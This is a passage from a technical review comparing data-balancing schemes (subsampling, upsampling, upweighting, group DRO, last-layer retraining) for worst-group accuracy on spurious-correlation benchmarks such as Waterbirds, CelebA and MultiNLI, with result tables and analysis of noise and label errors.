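The theory and the experiments suggest that extra majority examples help most when the network still has to learn its features, those features also apply to the minority, and the balanced subset would be too small to learn them from. They help less when pretraining has already supplied good features, or when most majority examples only repeat the spurious pattern.

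Chatterji and colleagues compiled published results and found that subsampling came within 1 to 4 points of the best method on most datasets. The exceptions were MultiNLI and an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, where the common classes have ten times as many images as the rare ones, the best method reached 59.5% accuracy and the one listed as subsampling reached 53.1%. Matching every class to the rarest would leave 50 images per class. That is very little for a network without pretraining, and many classes share useful features, so the majority data seem to help here.

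It may not be a test of subsampling, however. The figures come from *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019), where the entry is labeled "CB RS", probably for class-balanced resampling, which can repeat rare images instead of discarding common ones. Results reprinted in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Maximum Margin Loss* (2022) also make subsampling seem unlikely. At an imbalance of 100 to 1, the same entry has 33.8% accuracy, but matching the rarest class would leave only five images per class, and a network trained on so few would probably do much worse.

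The winning method is better evidence for the value of common examples. It gives rare classes larger margins and applies class weights only after the learning rate falls. The model can therefore learn features from the common images early in training, before the weights correct for the class imbalance. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of this schedule from that of the larger margins.

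Dharmasiri and colleagues provide a more direct look at what happens when common examples return. For each size of training subset, they drew images at random but kept the groups as equal as possible without repeating any image. Once a small group runs out, a larger subset has to include more of the common groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Share of data kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
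|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.0 (92.2) | 83.3 (92.0) | 75.0 (81.2) | 62.3 (69.4) |
| 10% | 88.6 (95.6) | 76.1 (92.0) | 72.2 (80.3) | 63.2 (73.2) |
| 40% | 83.3 (97.7) | 71.1 (92.6) | 72.0 (89.6) | 57.6 (78.6) |
| 60% | 77.6 (98.0) | 56.7 (95.3) | 70.8 (89.7) | 65.5 (80.5) |

On Waterbirds, a subset with 5% of the data is almost fully balanced. Doubling it to 10% introduced a mild imbalance but raised average accuracy by 3.4 points and hardly changed worst-group accuracy. Larger subsets raised average accuracy further but steadily lowered worst-group accuracy. The decline in worst-group accuracy was steeper on CelebA. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was highest with 60% of the data, which is consistent with common examples being more useful there.

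Small differences in this table are not reliable. The 5% and 10% subsets of CivilComments can both be perfectly balanced, yet worst-group accuracy was 2.8 points lower at 10%. These networks were also trained without loss weights, so the declines on Waterbirds and CelebA reflect the group imbalance that returns as the subsets grow and do not show that the extra images are useless.

Dharmasiri and colleagues used the same number of training steps for every subset size, so the network trained on 5% of Waterbirds went through its roughly 240 images 2,000 times. It still reached 89.0% accuracy on its worst group. With balanced data, repeating the images this many times evidently did not cause the collapse seen under upsampling.

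### Choosing examples by score

If subsampling must discard 95% of the data, one option is to keep a *coreset*, a small subset chosen to stand in for the whole dataset. Most selection methods score each example for difficulty and keep the hardest ones, on the assumption that easy examples are redundant.

One common score, EL2N, trains a preliminary network and measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. Examples that break a spurious pattern tend to have high scores, so keeping the hardest ones can reduce the correlation without any group labels. Dharmasiri and colleagues compared this with other selection rules on ten datasets. Except for the group-balanced choice, the rules used only class labels, and every subset balanced the classes as far as possible. Their worst-group accuracies with 5% of the data include:

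| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Random, groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 44.7 | 31.9 | 24.8 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 40.0 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 7.2 | 29.6 | 75.0 |
| MultiNLI | 32.5 | 3.2 | 37.7 | 62.3 |

At this size, drawing at random from balanced groups did better on all ten datasets than every rule based on EL2N or on distance from the nearest cluster of similar images or texts. The best rule without group labels varied by dataset. Keeping the easiest examples worked well on CelebA but badly on Waterbirds.

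Training on the hardest examples worked especially badly for the text datasets. On CivilComments, average accuracy fell to 11.1%, much worse than always answering "non-toxic". The hardest examples are often mislabelled or very unusual, so a model trained only on them can learn the wrong rule. Selecting the hardest examples worked better for larger subsets. With 40% of Waterbirds, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 58.2% for a random subset and 83.3% for a group-balanced one.

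The group-balanced choice has an advantage in these comparisons because it uses group labels, which the other rules lack. Dharmasiri and colleagues therefore also applied the difficulty score within each group. On Waterbirds and one version of UrbanCars, they kept the same number of examples from each group and varied only which ones. Choosing the hardest examples gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than choosing at random did. Equal group sizes are not enough for good worst-group accuracy if the examples within a group are unrepresentative.

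Selecting examples by difficulty changes the distribution within each group, which a random draw preserves on average. Removing the hardest 3% of examples before selecting the next hardest helped in several cases where simply selecting the hardest had failed badly, but the benefit depended on the dataset and the size of the subset.

Work on ordinary datasets without labelled groups supports the same conclusion. *Data Pruning* (2026) found that, at the most extreme levels of pruning, networks trained on randomly chosen examples outperformed those trained on examples chosen by score. This suggests that very small training sets need a mixture of easy and hard examples.

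## The schemes compared on standard benchmarks

In theory, each of the three schemes can do best under some conditions, so choosing between them requires measurements. The usual source is the study by Idrissi and colleagues, which compared ERM and two more elaborate methods with upsampling and subsampling, each applied to classes and to groups. The study did not test upweighting, so its results cannot be used to rank all three schemes.

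### One search for seven methods

The two elaborate methods were group DRO and Just Train Twice (JTT). JTT needs no group labels for training because it gives extra weight to the examples that a first network misclassifies.

Idrissi and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the image datasets and BERT on the text datasets. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and ran each one five times. The 7,000 training runs lasted up to 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the text datasets. They kept the combination and the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, so even the methods that trained without group labels used them for tuning.

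The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No group labels in training* | | | | | |
| ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| JTT | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| Class upsampling | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
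| Class subsampling | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
| *Group labels in training* | | | | | |
| Group upsampling | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

ERM did surprisingly well, trailing group upsampling in worst-group accuracy by only 2.1 points on Waterbirds and 4.6 on CelebA. In the 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, the gaps were 24 and 36 points. They shrank mainly because tuning improved ERM, raising its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 85.5%. CivilComments alone accounts for more than half of group upsampling's average gain over ERM.

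### Which differences exceed the noise

Group subsampling scores 1.5 points higher than group upsampling on Waterbirds and 1.3 higher on CelebA, but 0.7 lower on MultiNLI and 0.2 lower on CivilComments. The standard deviations over five runs imply standard errors of 0.9, 1.3, 0.6 and 1.1 points for these differences. Subsampling is ahead by about half a point on average, with a standard error of about half a point, so the study gives no good reason to prefer either scheme on accuracy.

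Idrissi and colleagues tested for differences between methods on each dataset at the 5% level. They found that the methods that train with group labels performed similarly, except group DRO on MultiNLI, and so did the others, except class subsampling on CivilComments. But their test can show only that the averages in a set are not all equal, not which one differs. On CivilComments, ERM is also more than 6 points below JTT and class upsampling, so class subsampling is not the only outlier.

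These error bars leave out some of the uncertainty, as the MultiNLI results show. The dataset's labels are almost perfectly balanced, so class subsampling discards only 309 of the 206,175 training pairs and is nearly identical to ERM. Yet class subsampling scored 64.9%, while ERM scored 67.6% and class upsampling, which also changes almost nothing on this dataset, scored 68.0%. The gap between class subsampling and ERM is more than three standard errors. The most likely cause is the hyperparameter search, which can find better settings for one method than for another. Gaps of up to about 3 points in this study may therefore be unrelated to the balancing scheme.

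By that standard, both forms of group balancing clearly beat ERM, by more than 10 points on CivilComments and by 5 or 6 on CelebA, though the CelebA figures are based on only 180 test photographs of blond men. Class upsampling clearly beats ERM only on CivilComments. Class subsampling clearly does worse than class upsampling on two datasets, much worse on CivilComments and somewhat worse on Waterbirds.

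The comparison with JTT is less reliable. On the image datasets, 50 draws cover up to half of the 105 combinations of the three basic settings, but less than 3% of the 1,890 combinations for JTT, which has two more settings. Later papers reprint higher JTT scores of 86.7% on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA, 72.6% on MultiNLI and 69.3% on CivilComments. These average 77.4%, which would put JTT slightly ahead of class upsampling instead of 2.1 points behind.

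### The MultiNLI exception

Group DRO leads the overall average only because of MultiNLI, where it beat group upsampling by 8.4 points. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2%, and group upsampling and group DRO both average 81.3%. The MultiNLI result looks solid, since the gap is about 15 standard errors and Sagawa and colleagues found a larger one, 12.9 points, in 2019.

Idrissi and colleagues blame both a remedy too strong for the mild spurious correlation and the loss of data from the common groups. They argue that upsampling also loses data, because training stops after a few epochs.

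These results are evidence against lost data as the main cause. The best upsampled network stopped training after two epochs. If each epoch draws as many pairs as the training set contains, the network had by then seen about 141,000 different pairs, including roughly two thirds of those in the common groups. Subsampling keeps only 9,126 pairs. Upsampling therefore saw about 15 times as many different examples but did only 0.7 points better. If lost data were the main cause, the difference should have been much larger.

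The idea that equal shares overcorrect has more support. If so, other fixed weights should do better. In last-layer experiments by Holstege and colleagues on the two-label version, learned group weights raised upweighting to the level of standard group DRO. This suggests that group DRO gains from finding better weights rather than from changing them during training. Nobody has confirmed this for the full three-label task. A test could record the average weight that group DRO gives each group, then train a new network with those weights fixed.

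Idrissi and colleagues also show a sentence pair that the group DRO network correctly labelled a contradiction and both balanced networks got wrong. The group DRO network was sensitive to the word "remembering", which conflicts with "forgot" in the second sentence. They call the example cherry-picked, so it illustrates their idea but is not evidence for it.

### Running time and model selection

Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, mostly for practical reasons. The table gives the full results of the two comparisons mentioned earlier. In one, they selected models by average validation accuracy, and in the other, they allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping. The changes are in points of average worst-group accuracy.

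| Method | Best average | Change without group labels in validation | Change with weak regularisation | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | −15.6 | −9.4 | 39 |
| JTT | 74.1 | −19.7 | −9.9 | 74 |
| Class upsampling | 76.2 | −13.1 | −6.5 | 39 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | −24.4 | −8.5 | 19 |
| Group upsampling | 78.4 | −17.2 | −12.0 | 33 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | −10.4 | −1.5 | 5 |
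| Group DRO | 80.5 | −14.9 | −10.3 | 39 |

With weak regularisation, group subsampling still reaches 77.3%, 7 points more than group DRO and 11 more than group upsampling. Its advantage is therefore largest for people who cannot do much tuning.

The times per epoch are medians over the datasets and don't account for how many epochs each method needs. On CelebA, the best subsampled network had processed about 45,000 images when it stopped, counting repeats, and the best upsampled one about a million. On Waterbirds, the best subsampled network had processed more images than the best upsampled one, 39,000 compared with 14,000. But every candidate in a search has to train long enough to find its best epoch. If all candidates run for the same number of epochs, as they did here, subsampling makes the whole search several times faster.

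The drops in the third column support the study's claim that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Class upsampling, which uses group labels only in validation, reaches 76.2%, while group subsampling with group labels only in training reaches 68.4%. Few people would face the second situation, because anyone with labelled training data can set some of it aside for validation, so the result is more useful as advice on annotation. If there is money to label only a few thousand examples, they should go into the validation set.

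Methods that train with group labels were also less sensitive to the choice of settings. Their worst-group accuracy varied by at most 2.7 points among the five best combinations of settings for each dataset. For class upsampling, the range was 8.0 points on MultiNLI and 15.7 on CivilComments. A search with fewer than 50 draws could easily have missed class upsampling's best result.

Joshi and colleagues found much larger effects when they looked at bad settings as well as good ones. On each dataset, the worst combination of settings within the recommended ranges gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best combination, averaged over methods. They also retuned several methods on UrbanCars, where an earlier paper had reported poor results for all of them. Trying 16 random combinations for each method improved worst-group accuracy by 23% on average, and by up to 37%.

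### More groups and more classes

Joshi and colleagues extended the comparison to datasets with up to 16 groups, training over 5,000 networks. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, reran the three with the best validation results three times each, and reported the best average. Besides SpuCoSun, they introduced SpuCoAnimals, which has two classes of birds and two of dogs, each with a typical background. Their balancing baseline is group upsampling.

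The table also includes progressive data expansion (PDE), which trains first on a small group-balanced subset and then gradually adds random examples from the remaining data. All figures are worst-group accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Groups | ERM | Group upsampling | Group DRO | PDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 85.7 | 90.3 |
| CelebA | 4 | 78.7 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
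| UrbanCars | 8 | 56.8 | 82.7 | 78.9 | 84.3 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 8 | 39.0 | 69.9 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
| SpuCoSun | 16 | 29.3 | 69.9 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| SpuCoSun (Fast) | 16 | 21.9 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 66.0 |

In the "Fast" version of SpuCoSun, the spurious objects vary less, so networks learn them sooner.

Balancing helps far more on the newer, harder datasets than on Waterbirds and CelebA, the older image datasets where Idrissi and colleagues measured small gains. Tuned ERM scores below 60% on all four newer datasets, and upsampling adds 26 to 43 points.

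Joshi and colleagues write that upsampling can beat group DRO on all datasets, but their own results put group DRO slightly ahead on CelebA and SpuCoSun (Fast). They also report the same worst-group accuracy (69.9%) and average accuracy (79.1%) for upsampling on both SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. If it is an error, upsampling's lead on one of the two datasets is unreliable.

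PDE beats upsampling on five of the six datasets, though only by 0.2 to 2.4 points. It begins like subsampling but does not permanently discard the common examples, which may be why it does well. The benchmark does not include plain subsampling, so we cannot tell from it how much PDE's later stages add.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also grew with the number of groups. Averaged over methods, it was at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. Joshi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of finding settings that suit every group, but acknowledge that the datasets differ in other ways. Part of the growth is a statistical artefact. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group, so if a classifier were 70% accurate on all 16 groups, chance alone would put the lowest measured accuracy about 5 points below 70%.

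### Clinical notes and other text

Tan and colleagues tested both resampling schemes on text from several sources, with the source as the spurious attribute. For example, a hospital that mostly collects notes from high-risk patients will have more notes that mention drug abuse, and a classifier can learn to recognise the hospital's style instead of the mentions of drug abuse.

In their training data, both labels and both sources were equally common, but the positive label was four times as frequent in one source as in the other. The test data reversed this pattern. They compared 18 methods, tuning each with 16 random combinations selected by worst-group validation accuracy, and then ran the best combination with five random seeds. Worst-group accuracies in percent include:

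| Method | Drug abuse (SHAC) | Hospital deaths (MIMIC) | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 ± 3 | 37 ± 6 | 51 ± 5 | 57 |
| Group DRO | 84 ± 3 | 36 ± 9 | 50 ± 5 | 57 |
| LISA | 87 ± 4 | 42 ± 5 | 56 ± 3 | 62 |
| Upsampling | 87 ± 2 | 47 ± 4 | 58 ± 4 | 64 |
| Subsampling | 87 ± 2 | 47 ± 5 | 61 ± 5 | 65 |

The two resampling schemes had the highest averages of all 18 methods. LISA, which blends pairs of training examples to weaken the correlation, came third. The ranking was similar on three further datasets, where the attribute was sex, race or genre. Tuning ERM was not a substitute for balancing here. Even when Tan and colleagues used the reversed test data to choose the best point to stop training, ERM was far less accurate on that data than on data with the original pattern.

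They take the results as a sign that discarding data can work better than repeating it. But the two schemes differ only on hate speech, by 3 points, which is about one standard error. The mild imbalance also favours subsampling. The four groups make up 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of the training data, so subsampling keeps 40% of it, compared with 4.7% of Waterbirds. No method predicted hospital deaths well, and even the balanced classifiers were right less than half the time on their worst group.

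Group DRO does not improve on ERM here, though it has elsewhere. The toolkit extends DomainBed, which was designed for data from several domains, so its version of group DRO may reweight sources rather than label-source pairs. Reweighting sources would not break the correlation, because it leaves the label frequencies within each source unchanged.

Neither of these benchmarks includes upweighting. Hill and colleagues compared all three schemes in 2025, but mainly for retraining the last layer. LaBonte and colleagues ran all three on newer image networks, but they balanced only classes and used standard settings. The evidence for upsampling over upweighting in fully trained networks therefore comes more from the studies of gradient noise than from a tuned comparison across benchmarks.

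### Old numbers in new papers

A new method looks better beside weak baselines, so it matters whether its developers tuned balancing themselves. In several recent papers, they did not. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* lists group upsampling scores that match those of Idrissi and colleagues on all four datasets, including the standard deviations, which suggests they were copied. Its group DRO scores come from a different source and include 91.4% on Waterbirds. Group DRO therefore appears to beat upsampling by 3.8 points on that dataset, but it was 0.5 points behind when both were tuned with the same search.

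Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, took most of their baselines from a 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, in which resampling reached only 77.7% on Waterbirds. The new method reached 91.2%, which is 13.5 points above that score but only 3.6 points above the group upsampling score of Idrissi and colleagues. The choice of baseline matters less on CelebA, where the benchmark's resampling score of 87.4% is 3 points above that of Idrissi and colleagues.

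Two other papers don't include group upsampling or subsampling among their baselines. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) generates synthetic images of rare subpopulations and takes its Waterbirds and CelebA baselines from the original papers. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a trained network's features to remove spurious ones. SAGE reaches 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, almost the same as group subsampling in the 2021 study, although it uses no group labels, even for validation.

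Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds show how much depends on the source of the numbers:

| Source of the scores | ERM | Resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| Joshi and colleagues | 80.1 | 88.1 | 85.7 |
| Park and colleagues | 69.1 | 77.7 | 78.6 |
| Luo and colleagues | 73.2 | – | 89.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 72.6 | – | 91.4 |

The ERM scores span 16 points, even though ERM involves no balancing. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports an even lower score, 64.9%. Some of this spread is legitimate, since a method that uses no group labels should be compared with an ERM baseline tuned without them. But the spread is about ten times the difference between group upsampling and group subsampling in the study that tuned both, so scores from separate papers cannot show which scheme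 is better.

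## Balancing only the last layer, and errors in the group labels

A network trained on Waterbirds learns features that describe an image and how much weight to give each feature. Balancing the data throughout training affects both. It takes less compute to train the network with plain ERM, keep its features fixed, and balance the data only when fitting a new final layer.

### Why fixed features need less balanced data

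ResNet-50, the image network in most of these studies, has about 24 million parameters. It turns each image into 2,048 features, and a linear classifier on those features has only 2,049 parameters. A few hundred balanced images is very little data for training the whole network but may be enough to fit the final layer. Subsampling also loses less information at this stage, because the network has already learned its features from all 4,795 training images.

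This works only if a network trained with ERM has features that describe the bird as well as the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on data without the correlation. Even a network that had seen no exceptions to the background pattern improved from 38.4% to 94%. These networks could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

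Pretraining on ImageNet photographs may have supplied many of the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images made of two stacked halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 that matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of cases, and the bottom half showed a harder object that always determined the label. When the top half always matched, the networks' predictions did not depend on the bottom half, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. But a linear classifier fitted to their features on balanced data could distinguish the bottom objects if these were digits or clothes. For photographs of cars and trucks, it could do so reliably only if the training data included some images whose top digit did not match the label.

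### Deep feature reweighting

The method that Kirichenko and colleagues built on this finding is called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the full training set, without group labels.
2. Remove the last layer and compute the features $\phi(x)$ of every example in a held-out set that has group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues use the validation set.
3. Draw a balanced subset $B$ by keeping the whole smallest group and equally many random examples from each other group.
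4. Fit a logistic regression to the subset. With two classes, this means minimising

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot\phi(x_i)+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|.$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten random subsets, and average the ten sets of weights.

Without a penalty, the classifier could memorise its training data, because a balanced Waterbirds subset has 532 images and each image has 2,048 features. An L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which drops features that contribute little. The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues choose it using half of the validation set, then refit the classifier on the whole set.

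The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets. The last column repeats the whole-network results of Idrissi and colleagues.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group subsampling, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 92.9 (94.2) | 89.1 |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.3 (91.3) | 85.6 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 74.7 (82.1) | 68.9 |
| CivilComments, separate categories | 55.6 (92.1) | 70.1 (87.2) | – |

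DFR's gains over ERM look larger than they would against a well-tuned baseline, since Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% on CelebA with ERM alone. Its advantage is that it needs very little tuning.

DFR has an advantage over whole-network subsampling on Waterbirds because the validation set gives it 133 extra waterbirds on land. On the other datasets, the validation set has fewer minority examples than the training set. In CelebA, for example, it has 182 blond men, compared with 1,387 in the training set. DFR still did better on these datasets, by 2.7 points on CelebA, or about five test photographs, and by a more convincing 5.8 points on MultiNLI.

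A new last layer can only use what the features contain. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network rely less on texture by retraining it on images repainted in artistic styles. On test images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, retraining only the last layer raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the repainted images raised it to 81.4%. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks sometimes discard useful attributes before the last layer. They fit the new classifier to features selected from all layers and report higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

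### Why averaging works for linear layers

DFR can average its ten classifiers because a linear classifier's score is linear in its parameters:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\big(w_k\cdot\phi(x)+b_k\big)=\bar w\cdot\phi(x)+\bar b.$$

The averaged classifier gives exactly the average of the ten scores. The logistic loss is convex, so the averaged classifier's loss on any dataset is at most the average of the ten losses.

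Neither property holds for a whole network. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, which equals $x$. Swapping the two units gives the same function. But averaging the parameters of the two versions averages each weight of 1 with a weight of $-1$, so every weight becomes zero and the network always outputs zero. Separately trained networks rarely learn matching features in the same positions. DFR's ten classifiers share one set of features, so each weight applies to the same feature in all ten.

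Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) measured the benefit of averaging classifiers fitted to different balanced subsets in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*. On CelebA, averaging raised worst-group accuracy from 84.1% to 87.3% and cut the standard deviation between runs from 3.3 points to 0.5. On three other datasets, it changed accuracy by less than half a point. CelebA probably gains most because one balanced subset keeps only about 4% of the retraining images. However, classifiers fitted to single subsets reached 86.1% in the paper's main CelebA experiment, so the true gain may be closer to 1 point than 3.

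### Balancing only the classes

DFR needs group labels for its held-out data. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested whether class labels are enough. They retrained the last layer on half of the validation set, using upsampling to balance either the classes or the groups. Their group-balanced version differs from the original DFR in using a fixed L2 penalty and no averaging. Worst-group accuracies in percent were:

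| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments, coarse | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, classes balanced | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Last layer, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Last layer, classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Last layer, groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Averaged over the four datasets, class-balanced retraining reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without class balancing. The class-balanced whole network in the first row already reaches 85% by the same measure, so the 94% is less impressive than it seems.

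The average also hides large differences between datasets. Class balancing matched DFR on Waterbirds, where the backgrounds are already equally common within each class of the validation set, and nearly matched it on CivilComments, where most of the imbalance is between classes. It fell 13 points short of DFR on CelebA because blond men still make up only 3% of the class-balanced data. It had nothing to correct on MultiNLI, where the labels were already balanced.

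Retraining the last layer can give a large gain even when the groups are unequal. LaBonte and colleagues started with balanced retraining sets and replaced part of the worst group with other examples of the same class. With a quarter of the worst-group examples left, retraining gave on average 67% of the improvement over ERM achieved with balanced sets. For CelebA, that meant 23 blond men and 161 blond women instead of 92 of each.

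They also found an apparent "free lunch" in setting aside a small part of the training set and using it only to retrain the last layer, instead of training on all the data with class balancing. Both parts had the same group imbalance, yet worst-group accuracy rose from 66.3% to 73.0% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 77.9% on CivilComments. It fell from 67.4% to 63.0% on MultiNLI, where the network may have needed the data set aside.

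Retraining the last layer on images the network had already trained on brought almost no gain, likely because the network had memorised them. Its features would then identify the label of each familiar waterbird on land, so balancing would not make the last layer rely more on the bird. The held-out results come from the best of four ways of splitting the data, which makes the difference between held-out and familiar images look somewhat larger than it is.

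### Why last-layer retraining works

In December 2025, Hill and colleagues tried to explain the free lunch. They first considered neural collapse, in which long training draws the features of all examples in a class towards a single point. Majority examples would largely determine where that point lies, which would bias the classifier. The features of new images would not collapse, so a maximum-margin boundary fitted to them might treat the groups more equally.

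Their measurements did not support this explanation. The features had not collapsed after more than three times the usual number of training steps. A retrained last layer was still some way from the maximum-margin direction after ten times the usual number. A group's smallest margin in the held-out data predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between $-0.14$ and 0.53 across the datasets.

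The researchers then varied the group balance of the training set and the retraining set separately, from 20 majority examples per minority example to equal numbers, while keeping the amount of data in each stage fixed. Retraining the last layer generally improved on ERM only if the retraining set was better balanced than the training set, and accuracy fell if it was less balanced. At a given level of balance, retraining the last layer gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network. The correlation between the two accuracies exceeded 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments but was weaker on CelebA. Each correlation is based on only five levels of balance.

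Hill and colleagues conclude that retraining the last layer has no special tendency to remove bias and succeeds mainly because of better-balanced data. On this account, the "free lunch" on CelebA and CivilComments arose because LaBonte and colleagues compared last-layer retraining with training the whole network using class-balanced upsampling, which collapses in long training on both datasets, and retraining the last layer repaired that damage.

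Hill and colleagues explain the Waterbirds result by the more balanced validation data. That cannot explain the gain from 72.6% to 77.4% when LaBonte and colleagues retrained on part of the training set. However, this gain is small enough that it could be partly chance, since the split was selected from four and the baseline had a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

MultiNLI was again an exception, as its worst-group accuracy fell when the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain that the best balance for this dataset gives the common groups more than an equal share. This supports the earlier suggestion that full balancing overcorrects on MultiNLI.

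### The three schemes on fixed features

The choice of scheme should matter less when training only the last layer than when training a whole network. With fixed features and a penalty on the weights, upweighting and upsampling minimise the same function, which has a single minimum. With enough training they should therefore reach the same classifier, even if gradient noise slows them down. Subsampling still differs because it fits fewer examples.

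Two studies provide worst-group accuracies for group balancing with correct labels:

| | Upsampling (LaBonte) | Subsampling (LaBonte) | Upweighting (Stromberg) | Subsampling (Stromberg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.4 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 92.1 |
| CelebA | 87.0 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| CivilComments | 81.8 | 79.2 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| MultiNLI | 70.8 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 73.2 |
| Average | 83.0 | 81.8 | 83.1 | 83.0 |

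In the first study, upsampling scored 1.2 points higher than subsampling on average. Most of that difference came from the text datasets, where the gaps were about two standard errors. In the second, upweighting and subsampling performed equally well. Subsampling's results varied by up to 1.2 points between runs, compared with less than 0.1 for upweighting. But the upweighting runs all solved the same problem with the same data, so their agreement doesn't show how the result would change with a different held-out set.

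Hill and colleagues found larger differences. On CelebA, group-balanced subsampling of the last layer consistently beat both upsampling and upweighting, however they had trained the rest of the network. Unlike the other two studies, they fitted the last layer without a penalty, which may explain the disagreement.

### When some group labels are wrong

DFR needs fewer group labels, but it still relies on them being correct. Errors matter most for small groups, because even a low error rate in a large group can produce as many mislabelled examples as a small group has members.

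Suppose 1% of the background labels in the Waterbirds training set are wrong. The group labeled "landbird on water" then contains about 182 of the 184 landbirds that are on water, plus about 35 of the 3,498 that are on land, so 16% of its 217 images are mislabeled. Inverse-frequency balancing gives each image in the group a weight of 5.5, so the 35 mislabeled images count 16 times as much as they should. Upsampling overrepresents them by the same factor in expectation.

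More generally, let $q$ be the minority's share of its class and $p$ the error rate of the group labels. Then a fraction $(1-p)q$ of the class is correctly labelled as minority, and a fraction $p(1-q)$ is majority but labelled as minority. These fractions are equal when $p=q$. In both Waterbirds classes $q$ is 5%, so with a 5% error rate, half of the images labelled as minority belong to the majority.

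Stromberg and colleagues derive how much of the correction survives. After balancing with the wrong labels, the true minority's share of its class is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{(1-p)q}{(1-p)q+p(1-q)}+\frac12\cdot\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

The first term comes from minority examples with the correct label and the second from those hidden in the majority. For Waterbirds, this gives:

| Wrong background labels | Intruders among "landbirds on water" | True landbirds on water, share of objective | Accuracy of the background rule on the balanced data | Worst-group accuracy in the model below |
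|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 25.0% | 50% | 97.7% |
| 1% | 16% | 21.0% | 58% | 97.3% |
| 5% | 50% | 12.6% | 75% | 95.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 8.2% | 84% | 93.9% |
| 20% | 83% | 4.7% | 91% | 89.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 2.5% | 95% | 80.8% |

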